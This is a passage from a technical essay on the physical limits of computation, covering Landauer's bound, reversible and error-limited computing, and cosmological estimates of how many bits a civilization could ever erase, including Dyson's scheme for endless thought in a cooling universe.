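The rate of change of a/t + bt with t is −a/t² + b, which is zero when t = √(a/b). At this step time, friction and errors each contribute √(ab), so the minimum total is 2√(ab).

Suppose friction uses up one bit of negentropy per step when a step takes a microsecond, and errors use up another bit every second. The best step time is then a millisecond. Each step uses 0.002 bits, so one bit is enough for 500 steps. A step that took a microsecond or a full second would use about one bit. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold would make the best step time ten times longer and the negentropy used per step ten times smaller. That amount could fall to zero only if errors stopped completely. Bennett and colleagues mention this trade-off in their reply to the idea of waiting for a colder universe, because it implies that a machine short of negentropy has a best speed at which to use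 it.

Levitin and Toffoli had already linked heat to speed in a different way. Quantum mechanics requires a qubit that changes state R times per second to have an energy proportional to R. If a fraction ε of the changes go wrong, the heat per change is at least hRε/2, where h is Planck's constant. The minimum energy lost as heat per change therefore rises with speed, but the entropy per change depends only on ε. Earley notes that they treated ε as independent of speed, whereas the newer proof works out how errors depend on speed. Earley's result is more relevant to a civilization with a limited supply of negentropy.

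The advantage of slow reversible machines over conventional ones also grows with size. Heat must leave through a machine's surface, which grows as the square of the radius r, while the number of parts grows as r³. Earley finds that the total speed of a conventional computer can grow only as r², while the total speed of a reversible one can grow as r to the power 5/2. Making the machines 10,000 times wider would increase the reversible design's advantage by a factor of 100, although each of its parts would run at a hundredth of the speed.

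### How close real devices come

Experiments support Landauer's bound for single bits. In one that Gurses describes, Antoine Bérut and colleagues pushed a microscopic bead into a chosen one of two wells, regardless of which well it started in. The heat released approached kT ln 2 as they did this more slowly. In *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) review further tests with light, trapped ions, nuclear magnetic resonance and superconducting devices, and note that practical erasure still releases far more heat than the bound requires.

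Some of the excess follows from how people build computers. Wolpert and colleagues describe it with *stochastic thermodynamics*, a theory of heat and entropy for small systems that may be far from equilibrium. They generalise Landauer's bound to any number of baths: the heat that enters each bath, divided by its temperature, must add up to at least the entropy that the computer loses. Anything above that minimum is wasted, and they identify several unavoidable sources of waste:

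- **Speed.** The waste is at least D²/(2A) in units of k, where D is the total change in the probabilities of the machine's states and A is the average number of jumps between states. Resetting a random bit gives D = 1, so a process with 50 jumps must waste at least 0.01 k.
- **Correlations.** If two random bits are copies of each other, together they contain one bit of entropy. Two erasers that treat them separately produce two bits, even if each works perfectly.
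- **Clocks.** A physical process can be perfectly efficient for only some statistical mixtures of starting states. A clocked processor repeats the same process while the statistics of its data change, so most cycles start from a mixture that does not suit it.
- **Precision.** For machines in a steady state, making a flow such as the current through a circuit more regular requires more entropy.

Landauer's bound is the right starting point for the long-run question, because every source of dissipation on this list adds to it. A civilization with a given amount of negentropy will therefore erase fewer bits than the ideal exchange allows. Wolpert and colleagues call the bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers, which is fair for an engineer who wants to predict how much electricity a computer will use.

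The table compares real devices with the bound at 300 K, using energies that Gurses collected.

| Device | Energy per bit (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s | 0.9 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| El Capitan supercomputer, whole machine | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 90 million |
| Logic gate in a practical circuit, with wiring | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 million |
| High-performance logic gate | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 230,000 |
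| Smallest transistor in one older chip technology | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 11,000 |
| Ribosome assembling a protein | 9.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 32 |

The figure for a high-performance gate, which Gurses uses to represent current technology, comes from a 2023 industry roadmap. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that modern computers use a billion times the minimum energy. This larger figure is plausible for whole machines, which also use energy for memory and communication. El Capitan uses about 6 billion times the minimum for each arithmetic operation on 64-bit numbers.

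Reliability explains only a small part of the gap. Gurses notes that a step driven forwards by an energy E is e^(E/kT) times as likely to run forwards as backwards, so limiting the fraction of reversed steps to p takes about kT ln(1/p) per step. Limiting failures to one in 10²⁰ then requires 46 kT, or 66 times Landauer's bound. But a switch driven slowly enough can reach any reliability using energy close to the bound, so today's gates have a lot of room for improvement.

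### Why computation stops at equilibrium

No computer, however well designed, could keep running in full equilibrium. Earley illustrates this with a simple chemical computer. Its states are molecules that represent successive steps of a program, and it runs on a supply of "plus" and "minus" molecules. A forward step turns a plus into a minus, and a backward step does the reverse. If there are 505 plus molecules for every 495 minus ones, the computer slowly advances, and each net step produces about 0.02 k of entropy. As it runs, the difference between the two numbers shrinks. When it reaches zero, forward and backward steps are equally common, so the program makes no progress on average.

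The same computer could no longer correct its errors. Error correction needs blank bits, and in equilibrium every bit that can change is as random as its energy allows. Resetting a bit would require a reservoir that could absorb more entropy, and none would remain.

A computer can run even when the matter and radiation around it are in equilibrium, because its blank memory and unused fuel are stores of negentropy. It could run until errors and friction had used them up, and only then would the whole system be in equilibrium.

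## How many bits can ever be erased

The number of bits a civilization can erase depends on how much energy it controls, how disordered that energy already is, and how cold a place it can find for its waste heat. The entropy of the cosmic horizon limits the total to about 5 × 10¹²¹ bits. Estimates for particular schemes range from 10⁹⁰ to nearly 10¹²¹ bits. The number of reversible steps can be far larger, because a step that erases nothing need not use up any energy.

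### From energy to bits

Suppose a civilization has a resource with energy U and entropy S, such as a hot rock or a tank of hydrogen, and a bath at temperature T. It runs engines on the resource and uses the work to reset random bits. It stops when the resource has come to the temperature of the bath, with energy U₀ and entropy S₀ left. All the energy that has left the resource is now heat in the bath, including the work, because resetting bits turns work into heat. The bath has therefore gained entropy (U − U₀)/T. By the second law, this gain must at least equal the entropy that the resource and the memory have lost, so the number of erased bits N satisfies

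N k ln 2 ≤ (U − U₀)/T − (S − S₀).

If very little energy and entropy remain in the resource at the end, the most bits it can erase is

N = (U/T − S)/(k ln 2).

The same limit can be calculated from free energy or from entropy. The right-hand side of the inequality, multiplied by T, is the fall in the resource's free energy, U − TS. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, give this quantity as the most work that a system can do while coming to equilibrium with a bath. Dividing that work by Landauer's bound gives N. Without the factor of T, the right-hand side is the total entropy that the resource and the bath would have gained if the resource had cooled without an engine.

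The resource's own entropy can take up most of the bath's gain. For a resource with constant heat capacity C and initial temperature T₁, Bennett and colleagues derive

N = C[T₁/T − 1 − ln(T₁/T)]/(k ln 2).

A litre of water at 90 °C beside a lake at 10 °C could supply the energy to erase 1.5 × 10²⁵ bits. About 88 per cent of the entropy that enters the lake would come from the water, and the other 12 per cent from the erased bits.

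For a concentrated store of energy, the correction for the store's own entropy is negligible. A kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy yields 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which would raise the entropy of a heat bath at 2.725 K by 3.3 × 10¹⁶ joules per kelvin. A kilogram of water at room temperature has an entropy of only about 4,000 joules per kelvin. Dividing the energy by Landauer's bound is therefore accurate enough, and shows that a kilogram could supply the energy to erase about 3.4 × 10³⁹ bits.

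### The most energy that one place can collect

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculated how much energy a civilization could ever gather in one place in an accelerating universe. In their scenario, a civilization sends out a shell of self-replicating machines at almost the speed of light. Wherever the machines find matter, they convert all its mass into radiation and beam it home. One suggested method is to squeeze the matter into tiny black holes, which would evaporate in about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Sending radiation works better than sending matter because expansion reduces the kinetic energy of slow-moving matter faster than it reduces the energy of light.

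The calculation assumes exponential expansion at a constant rate H, which puts the event horizon at a distance of c/H. The machines' outward journey and the light's return must together fit within that distance. Only matter within half that distance is therefore useful, and this region has one eighth of the volume within c/H.

The returning light also loses energy. Let x be the matter's present distance as a fraction of c/H. When the machines arrive, space has stretched by a factor of 1/(1 − x) since they left. When the light gets home, the factor is 1/(1 − 2x). The fraction of the energy that survives is therefore

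(1 − 2x)/(1 − x).

Matter a quarter of the way to the horizon delivers two thirds of its energy, and matter halfway there delivers none.

Adding up the shells of matter, Krauss and Starkman obtain

E = Ωc⁵/(128GH),

where Ω is matter's share of today's total energy density, about 30 per cent. This is 1/64 of the energy of all the matter within c/H, or 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. With the expansion rate they used, the horizon temperature is about 2.8 × 10⁻³⁰ K and Landauer's bound is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing the energy by this bound gives their limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. They add that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months for more than 600 years, since 400 doublings multiply it by about 10¹²⁰.

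The sum over shells appears to contain a mistake. A thin shell at x contributes in proportion to x²(1 − 2x)/(1 − x), and adding the shells from x = 0 to x = ½ gives 17/24 − ln 2, or 0.0152. The published result corresponds to 1/192, or 0.0052, which requires an extra factor of (1 − x)³ in each shell. That factor is how much the matter thins out before the machines reach it, but the shell's volume grows in the same proportion, so its mass doesn't change. Without the extra factor, the energy is 2.9 times larger, at 1.0 × 10⁶⁸ joules, and the limit is 3.9 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

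The expansion is also not yet purely exponential. Krauss and Starkman estimate that allowing for this would roughly double the energy, but they leave the correction out of their printed total. Repeating the corrected calculation with 31.5 per cent matter and today's measured expansion rate gives about 1.8 × 10⁶⁸ joules, enough to erase 8.5 × 10¹²⁰ bits at the final horizon temperature of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K.

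About 85 per cent of the matter in this total is dark matter, and nobody knows whether machines could convert it into radiation. Ordinary matter alone would provide enough energy to erase about 1.3 × 10¹²⁰ bits, which happens to be close to the 2004 figure.

Storing the energy would also be difficult. The full 1.8 × 10⁶⁸ joules has a mass of 2 × 10⁵¹ kilograms and would collapse into a black hole if confined within a radius of about 300 million light-years.

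The printed limit equals the horizon's entropy in bits multiplied by Ω/64. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (Vakili, 2026) gives the identity behind this. In a flat universe, the horizon's entropy in bits, multiplied by Landauer's bound at the horizon temperature, equals the total energy inside the horizon. A given fraction of that energy is therefore enough to erase, at that temperature, a number of bits equal to the same fraction of the horizon's entropy. Vakili stresses that the identity follows from the definitions and does not mean that anyone could use this energy to erase the horizon's information. In de Sitter space, all the energy inside the horizon comes from the cosmological constant, and no known process can turn it into work.

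The 2004 limit does not cover every conceivable technology, because someone might find a better way to collect energy. Gurses uses the horizon to set a more general limit. A civilization inside one horizon cannot dispose of more entropy than the horizon can hold, which allows at most about 5 × 10¹²² erasures in all. The limit is lower for a civilization starting today, because the horizon already has about 90 per cent of its final entropy. The remaining 3.2 × 10¹²¹ k or so allows at most about 5 × 10¹²¹ future erasures.

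### What a supercluster could pay for

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, made smaller estimates as part of an argument for waiting until the universe is colder. They consider a civilization that fills a sphere with a radius of 50 megaparsecs, or about 160 million light-years, and radiates its heat from the surface. If it uses power P, the surface temperature is

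T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_h⁴]^(1/4),

where r is the radius, T_h is the horizon temperature and σ is the constant that relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. A power of one watt would keep the whole sphere at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K and pay for 3.8 × 10³³ erasures per second.

A fixed supply of energy can erase more bits if it is used more slowly. Cutting the power by a factor of 10,000 lowers the surface to a tenth of its temperature, so each erasure takes a tenth as much energy. The supply then lasts 10,000 times as long and erases ten times as many bits. The table gives the paper's three cases, with the number of erasures recalculated from its other figures.

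| Power | Temperature | Duration | Erasures as printed | Erasures recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10³³ years | 10⁸⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ |
| About 10¹⁰ W | 10⁻⁸ K | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 2 × 10⁹³ |
| About 10⁻⁷⁵ W | Near 10⁻³⁰ K | At least 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹¹⁵ |

The printed total for the fastest case is too low by a factor of about 25 billion. Running at 5.7 × 10²¹ watts for 10³³ years (3.2 × 10⁴⁰ seconds) uses 1.8 × 10⁶² joules. At 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, Landauer's bound is 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ joules per bit, so that energy could erase up to 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ bits.

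All three cases use about the same energy, which corresponds to a mass of 2 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms. Sandberg and colleagues describe this mass as the supercluster's ordinary matter, but their inventory lists 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms of stars and 4.7 × 10⁴⁶ kilograms of gas between the galaxies. Using all the ordinary matter would multiply each total by about 25.

The supercluster would also have to stay together. The paper quotes a rule that a structure of this radius remains bound only if its mass exceeds about 7.5 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms, but its inventory, including dark matter, totals 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms. The civilization would therefore have to gather the matter more tightly before expansion pulled it apart. That would leave the civilization with a smaller radiator unless it built one separately.

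The fastest case runs until protons decay, which the calculation assumes will happen after 10³³ years. A longer proton lifetime would change the total little, because the total grows only as the fourth root of the time available. A lifetime ten times as long would add less than 80 per cent.

The middle case uses 10⁻⁸ K because cooling matter further would no longer let it store more bits. Heat limits how small a reliable bit can be above that temperature, but at lower temperatures the limit is set by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. The middle case also requires matter to last for 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, and many theories predict that protons decay much sooner.

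The radiation formula does not apply to the coldest case, because it requires a surface much larger than the wavelengths it emits. Near the horizon temperature, the typical wavelength would be over 10²⁷ metres, about 800 times the radius of the sphere and several times the distance to the horizon. Bennett and colleagues raise a related doubt about treating the background radiation as an infinite bath, since a finite volume gives access to only a finite number of its possible waves. The available energy would in principle be enough to erase 10¹¹⁵ bits, but nobody has described a radiator that could get rid of the heat.

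### Black holes as cold sinks

Large black holes are already much colder than the cosmic background radiation, so a joule of waste heat put into one could carry away the entropy of more erased bits than a joule radiated into space. Sandberg and colleagues mention black holes in a footnote as an alternative place to put waste heat.

The Milky Way's central black hole has a temperature of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ K, and the one in the galaxy M87 about 10⁻¹⁷ K. Suppose a civilization has energy equal to the mass of the Sun, 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. It could erase 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits by releasing that energy as heat into today's sky. Using the Milky Way's black hole as the heat sink would raise this to 1.2 × 10⁸⁴ bits, and using M87's would raise it to 1.8 × 10⁸⁷. A heat sink at the final temperature of the cosmological horizon would allow about 8.5 × 10⁹⁹ bits.

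Getting heat into the black hole without losing most of this advantage is difficult. Radiation at the hole's own temperature has a typical wavelength about 16 times the hole's radius, so the hole absorbs very little of it. Warmer radiation enters more easily but carries less entropy per joule. M87's black hole could absorb only about 1.5 gigawatts of heat radiation at a thousandth of a kelvin, and each joule would allow only 2,700 times as many bits to be erased as a joule released into today's sky.

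A civilization could instead lower containers of waste heat towards the hole on cables. Gravity does work on the containers as they descend, and the civilization can recover part of that energy, so the same entropy enters the hole with less energy. In principle, this can approach the limit set by the hole's temperature. Nobody knows how to make cables or containers that would survive close to the hole.

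A black hole gets colder as it absorbs energy, which makes it an even better sink. If a civilization put all 2 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms from the supercluster estimates into a single black hole, the hole's entropy would reach about 10¹⁰⁷ k. The civilization could have erased up to 1.5 × 10¹⁰⁷ bits in the process, about 10¹⁴ times as many as in the 10⁻⁸ K case.

Gurses calculates that, because of the cosmological constant, a black hole without charge or spin cannot become colder than √3 times the horizon temperature of empty space, or about 3.8 × 10⁻³⁰ K, which it reaches at its greatest possible mass. While growing to that mass, it can absorb at most about 10¹²² k of entropy, a third of the entropy of empty space. Near the maximum, it can absorb almost no more. The temperature of charged or spinning black holes can approach zero, but the limit on the entropy of the whole region still applies.

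A black hole can also be a source of energy once its surroundings are colder than it is. Its mass-energy U and entropy S satisfy S = U/(2T_b), where T_b is its temperature, so its free energy beside a bath at temperature T is

U − TS = U[1 − T/(2T_b)].

If the bath and the black hole have the same temperature, this is half the black hole's energy, as Reilly and Lloyd found. For M87's black hole and a bath at the temperature of the cosmological horizon, it is all of the black hole's energy except about one part in 10¹³.

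Using a black hole first as a sink for waste heat and later as a source of energy does not increase the total number of bits that can be erased. Filling the hole with waste heat until its entropy is S erases at most S/(k ln 2) bits. If the hole then holds energy U and the final temperature is T, its evaporation can erase another (U/T − S)/(k ln 2) bits. The sum is U/(kT ln 2), the same number that the original energy would have erased if used directly at temperature T.

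### Steps that erase nothing

Reversible logic needs energy to run, but it can return it afterwards. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that energy limits how fast a system can change state. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to move to a completely distinguishable state.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies. If energy Eₙ has probability pₙ, the overlap between the state at the start and the state after time t is

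A(t) = Σ pₙe^(−iEₙt/ħ).

The two states are completely distinguishable only when A(t) is zero. For any y that is not negative, cos y ≥ 1 − (2/π)(y + sin y). Setting y = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over all the energies gives

Re A ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im A,

where Re A and Im A are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap. Both are zero when the states are completely distinguishable, so t must be at least πħ/(2E).

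This allows 2E/(πħ) changes per second, or 6 × 10³³ for each joule. A system can reach that rate by switching back and forth between two states. For a long sequence of new states, the maximum rate is half that, which is why Margolus and Levitin give 3 × 10³³ operations per second per joule. Most later estimates use the higher rate, as do the figures below.

The total number of steps in a time t is at most 2Et/(πħ), which grows for as long as the computer keeps its energy. The number of erasures is fixed at E/(kT ln 2). Setting the two equal cancels the energy and gives

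t = πħ/(2kT ln 2).

At 10⁻⁸ K, computing steps would outnumber all possible erasures in less than two thousandths of a second. The supercluster's 1.8 × 10⁶² joules could in principle drive 10⁹⁶ steps per second, which is about 500 times the total number of erasures the same energy could ever power. At the horizon temperature, each erasure takes so little energy that steps would overtake erasures only after about 250 billion years.

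That delay explains another result of Krauss and Starkman. They considered machines that compute with matter where they find it and send home only the results. A machine at distance x has (1/H) ln[(1 − x)/x] before its messages can no longer reach home. At x = ¼, halfway to the 2004 calculation's outer limit, this is about 15 billion years. Using the Margolus–Levitin bound, they count 1.6 × 10¹¹⁹ steps in all and compare this with the 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for energy collected at home. Their sum has the same extra factor of (1 − x)³ as before, and removing it gives 4 × 10¹¹⁹ steps. The comparison favours the central store partly because it counts reversible steps for the distant machines but erasures for the store.

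Gurses applies the bound to the mass of the largest black hole possible inside one horizon, and calculates that the whole region can perform at most 2.3 × 10¹⁰³ operations per second.

### What limits the number of steps

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a system passes through distinguishable states, which is not quite the same as limiting how fast it computes. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) presents a design for a quantum computer that performs any number of logical operations while passing through only a few distinguishable states. Its program counter is spread like a wave over many steps at once. As the wave advances, it still largely overlaps its earlier position, so the machine's overall state changes slowly even though the wave passes many operations.

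The program begins and ends with idle steps. The whole wave starts on idle steps, before any of the calculation has happened, and by the end nearly all of it has passed the last real operation. In Jordan's worked example, measuring the wave at the end gives the finished answer at least 88 per cent of the time. The ratio of speed to energy grows in proportion to the number of operations, so energy alone does not limit speed.

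Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed and suggests two other possible limits. If qubits have a maximum density ρ and signals a maximum speed v, an operation on two neighbouring qubits takes a time of at least about 1/(vρ^(1/3)). A limit on the strength of the forces between qubits might also cap the speed. Nobody has shown that his low-energy machines could tolerate noise. The Margolus–Levitin figures are therefore a good guide for computers in which every operation produces a clearly different state, but they are not a proven maximum for all computers.

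In practice, errors impose a much lower limit. Reilly and Lloyd point out that the supply of blank bits must grow in proportion to the number of steps, however small the error rate. At an error rate of one in 10¹⁰, each step uses about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ blank bits, so each erasure supports about 300 million steps. At one in 10²⁰, each erasure supports more than 10¹⁸ steps. No known law sets a minimum error rate for all machines, so a fixed number of erasures does not imply the same number of steps for every machine.

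The civilization must also remove errors as fast as they occur. In the 10⁻⁸ K case, the supercluster's radiator can remove only about 10⁴¹ bits per second. With one error in 10¹⁰ steps, the computer could sustain about 3 × 10⁴⁹ steps per second, a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁶ its energy would allow. It would perform about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ steps before its energy ran out.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives a similar limit from the speed of light. Errors arise throughout a computer's volume but have to leave through its surface. Even if all its bits travelled outwards at the speed of light, the fraction of operations that go wrong could not exceed about the time one bit takes to change divided by the time a signal takes to cross the machine. A larger computer working at the same speed therefore needs a lower error rate.

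Size also slows any calculation whose steps depend on one another, because a signal takes 326 million years to cross the supercluster. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that even 10³⁴ years would allow only about 10²⁵ rounds in which every part receives results from all the others. A civilization could therefore use most of its computing steps only on tasks it can divide among many nearly independent computers.

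### The totals

The table's conversion from energy to erasures is based on the second law, and its rates for distinguishable steps are based on the Margolus–Levitin theorem. These rates assume that all the mass-energy drives the logic, and they ignore errors. The limits for the whole horizon also assume that the horizon's entropy is real, that the generalised second law holds and that dark energy stays constant. The remaining rows depend on machines that nobody knows how to build.

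| Resource | Main assumption | Erasures | Maximum steps | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything within one horizon | All the horizon's entropy counts | 5 × 10¹²² | 2.3 × 10¹⁰³ per second | Conditional upper bound |
| Everything within one horizon | Only the remaining entropy gap counts | 5 × 10¹²¹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰³ per second | Conditional upper bound |
| Matter beamed home, 2004 estimate | Total conversion and purely exponential expansion | 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰¹ per second | Engineering guess with a probable error |
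| Matter beamed home, corrected | Total conversion, including dark matter | 8.5 × 10¹²⁰ | 10¹⁰² per second | Engineering guess |
| Distant matter used on the spot | Results must reach home | – | 4 × 10¹¹⁹ in total | Engineering guess |
| 2 × 10⁴⁵ kg from a supercluster | Radiator near 10⁻³⁰ K | 2 × 10¹¹⁵ | 10⁹⁶ per second | Energy limit only, with no workable radiator |
| The same mass | Waste heat fed to one black hole | 1.5 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 10⁹⁶ per second | Capacity from accepted theory, delivery a guess |
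| The same mass | Radiator at 10⁻⁸ K | 2 × 10⁹³ | 10⁹⁶ per second | Engineering guess |
| The same mass | Radiator at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 10⁹⁶ per second | Engineering guess |
| One kilogram of matter | Total conversion, heat released into today's sky | 3.4 × 10³⁹ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ per second | Energy limit from the second law, conversion a guess |

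## Whether a finite store of energy could support endless computation

Any estimate of how many bits a store of energy can erase assumes a lowest temperature for the waste heat. If the surroundings kept cooling for ever, a finite store could erase an unlimited number of bits. Suppose a civilization spends half its energy now, a quarter when the sky is half as warm, an eighth when it is a quarter as warm, and so on. Landauer's bound halves each time the instalment does, so every instalment erases the same number of bits, and the instalments never end. In general, the number of bits is

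N = ∫ (dE/dt)/(kT ln 2) dt,

where dE/dt is the rate of spending. *Universe creation on a computer* points out, following John Barrow and Frank Tipler, that this integral can be infinite even when the total energy spent is finite.

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a plan for life to continue forever on a finite store of energy. Twenty years later, Krauss and Starkman replied that no such plan could work in any expanding universe. Both sides eventually agreed that it fails if there is a cosmological constant, but they still disagreed about a universe without one.

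### Thinking more slowly in the cold

Dyson wrote about living creatures, but his argument applies to any system that processes information. He assumed that consciousness depends on a creature's structure and not on particular molecules. A mind that needed flesh and blood would also need warmth and steady power, and would eventually exhaust its galaxy's energy.

His main assumption is the *biological scaling hypothesis*. Let H be a creature's Hamiltonian, the operator that fixes its possible energies and how it changes over time. Suppose someone builds a copy with Hamiltonian

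H_c = λUHU⁻¹,

where U translates each state of the original into a state of the copy and λ multiplies every energy. If the copy's surroundings are at λ times the original temperature, then the copy is alive and has the same experiences, but everything in it happens at λ times the original speed. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible. A state of energy E changes at a rate proportional to E, and heat disturbs it with a probability that depends on E/kT. Scaling energy and temperature together therefore slows every process equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Dyson acknowledged that nobody could test the hypothesis.

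It follows that a creature's experience depends on its temperature θ as well as on the time that passes. Dyson defined *subjective time* as

u(t) = f ∫ θ dt,

with f = 1/(300 K × 1 second), so that a person at 300 K has one "moment of consciousness" per second. He described a creature's complexity by Q, the entropy it produces per moment. A person gives off about 200 watts, which at 300 K is roughly 10²³ bits per second, so Q is about 10²³ bits. For all of humanity he used 10³³ bits.

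A creature produces entropy at a rate of kQfθ, and getting rid of entropy at temperature θ takes θ times as much energy. Apart from a factor of ln 2, its power consumption is therefore

m = kfQθ².

Halving the temperature halves the speed of thought but cuts the power to a quarter, so each subjective moment takes half as much energy. If the temperature θ falls with time t as t⁻ᵖ, subjective time is infinite when p is at most 1, and total energy use is finite when p is greater than ½. A finite store of energy therefore appears to allow endless thought when ½ < p ≤ 1. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Survival in an older and colder universe*, Dyson explained that cold helps because life depends on the ratio of signal to noise, not on absolute amounts of energy.

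In a collapsing universe, by contrast, the background temperature rises so steeply near the end that a creature would need infinite energy to experience a finite subjective time.

### Getting rid of the heat

The creature must also radiate its waste heat. Dyson proved that N electrons at temperature θ can radiate at most

I = 2.84 Ne²(kθ)³/(mₑħ²c³),

where e and mₑ are the electron's charge and mass (in the older electrical units he used). This limit falls as θ³, while the heat falls only as θ². Below some temperature, the creature cannot get rid of its heat fast enough. Setting the two equal gives

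θ_min = (Q/N) × (137/2.84) × (ħf/k) × (mₑc²/k).

Since ħf/k is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and mₑc²/k is 5.9 × 10⁹ K, the formula gives a minimum temperature of Q/N times 7 × 10⁻³ K, not the Q/N times 10⁻¹² K that Dyson gives and later papers repeat. Dyson assigned humanity the 10⁴² electrons in the Earth's biosphere, so Q/N is 10⁻⁹ and the minimum temperature is about 7 × 10⁻¹² K. At that temperature, energy equal to the Sun's mass would run out after about 2 × 10⁵⁴ years.

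His solution was hibernation. The society is awake for only a fraction g of the time, and its radiator keeps giving off heat while it sleeps. Subjective time and average power become

u = f ∫ gθ dt and m = kfQgθ²,

and the minimum temperature is multiplied by g. A society that sleeps more can therefore be colder when it is awake. Dyson let both g and θ/θ₀ fall as (t/t₀)^(−α), where θ₀ is 300 K and t₀ is the present age of the universe. The rate of thought then falls as t^(−2α), so subjective time is infinite if α is less than ½. The power falls as t^(−3α), so total energy is finite if α is greater than ⅓. With α = ⅜, the integrals are

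u = 4fθ₀t₀(t/t₀)^(1/4) and E = 8kfQθ₀²t₀.

In Freeman Dyson's scheme, the amount of computation grows forever, but the total energy it uses is finite. He estimated that a society as complex as humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules in all, which the Sun radiates in a little over four hours (Dyson wrote eight). He also estimated that a galaxy's energy could support a society 10²⁴ times as complex.

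The table follows this schedule. It assumes that the background keeps cooling and that matter lasts.

| Age of the universe (years) | Temperature when awake | Fraction of time awake | Average time per moment | Moments from now | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 300 K | All | 1 second | 0 | 100% |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.3 K | 1 in 1,000 | 12 days | 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ K | 1 in 10⁶ | 32,000 years | 10²² | 1% |
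| 1.4 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ K | 1 in 10⁹ | 32 billion years | 10²⁴ | 0.1% |

The result depends less on the scaling hypothesis than it seems to. A radiator can remove heat at a rate proportional to θ³, and each moment of thought produces heat proportional to θ, so the long-run rate of thought can be proportional to θ² however fast the society thinks when awake. But the heat per moment of thought must keep falling with temperature, and the radiator must keep working.

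### Whether anyone could collect more energy

Krauss and Starkman argue that a society could never collect unlimited energy, even in a universe where the energy within its view grows for ever, so it would have to economise to keep computing. Their argument does not depend on a cosmological constant.

Matter has to come to the collector, and only gravity can attract it from very far away. In most expanding universes, expansion eventually overcomes gravity on large scales, so each object can attract only a finite mass. In a flat universe that contains only matter, larger and larger structures may keep forming, but the matter they gather eventually collapses into black holes.

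Radiation arrives by itself, and the best collector would be a black hole, whose area grows with the square of its mass. But the radiation thins out so quickly that the hole absorbs only a finite amount, unless it starts with about 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe. Krauss and Starkman also considered cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. A civilization might cut them up for fuel, but pairs of black holes would eventually form along the strings and consume them.

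Dyson had assumed a finite store, so this objection does not affect his calculation, but it matters to anyone who hopes for a continuing supply. Barrow and Hervik (2003), in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, proposed one such source. If space expands faster in some directions than in others, light travelling in different directions stretches by different amounts. Photons that start at the same temperature end up at different ones, and an engine can run on the difference. The energy comes from very long gravitational waves that keep the expansion uneven.

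In many universes with negative curvature and no cosmological constant, this unevenness lasts forever. The average scale factor grows as t^(1/(1+2Σ)), where the constant Σ measures how uneven the expansion is. Barrow and Hervik found that the total information processed can grow without limit even if Σ is tiny, provided the engine's efficiency falls no faster than t^(−δ), where δ < 2(1 − 2Σ)/(1 + 2Σ). Space must also be infinite, because universes of this type that close up on themselves must expand evenly.

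Barrow and Hervik's total applies to a comoving volume, which grows without limit. A machine with a fixed collecting area would intercept a share of that volume's radiation that falls as t to the power −2(1 − Σ)/(1 + 2Σ). That share always falls faster than the efficiency is allowed to, so a machine of fixed size could process only a finite amount of information. Barrow and Hervik show that disequilibrium can last forever, but not that a civilization with finite matter could use it forever.

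### Clocks, radiators and repairs

A hibernating society needs something to wake it. In a popular article, *The Fate of Life in the Universe* (1999), Krauss and Starkman imagine a clock made of two balls that drift towards each other and ring a bell when they meet. A longer sleep requires slower balls, and eventually the uncertainty principle makes it impossible to aim them accurately enough to meet.

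How long this takes depends on the clock. After a time t, the position of a free ball of mass m is uncertain by at least about √(ħt/m). For one-kilogram balls, the uncertainty reaches ten centimetres after about 3 × 10²⁴ years. If each waking period lasted for one moment of thought, Dyson's schedule would first need sleeps that long when the universe was about 6 × 10⁵² years old. Larger and heavier balls would work for longer, but no clock of fixed size and mass would work for ever.

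The clock also uses energy. If the energy per alarm falls in proportion to the society's temperature, infinitely many alarms use a finite total, as the thoughts do. If every alarm uses at least some fixed amount, any finite store runs out. Krauss and Starkman expect the store to run out and say that nobody has proposed a mechanism that avoids it.

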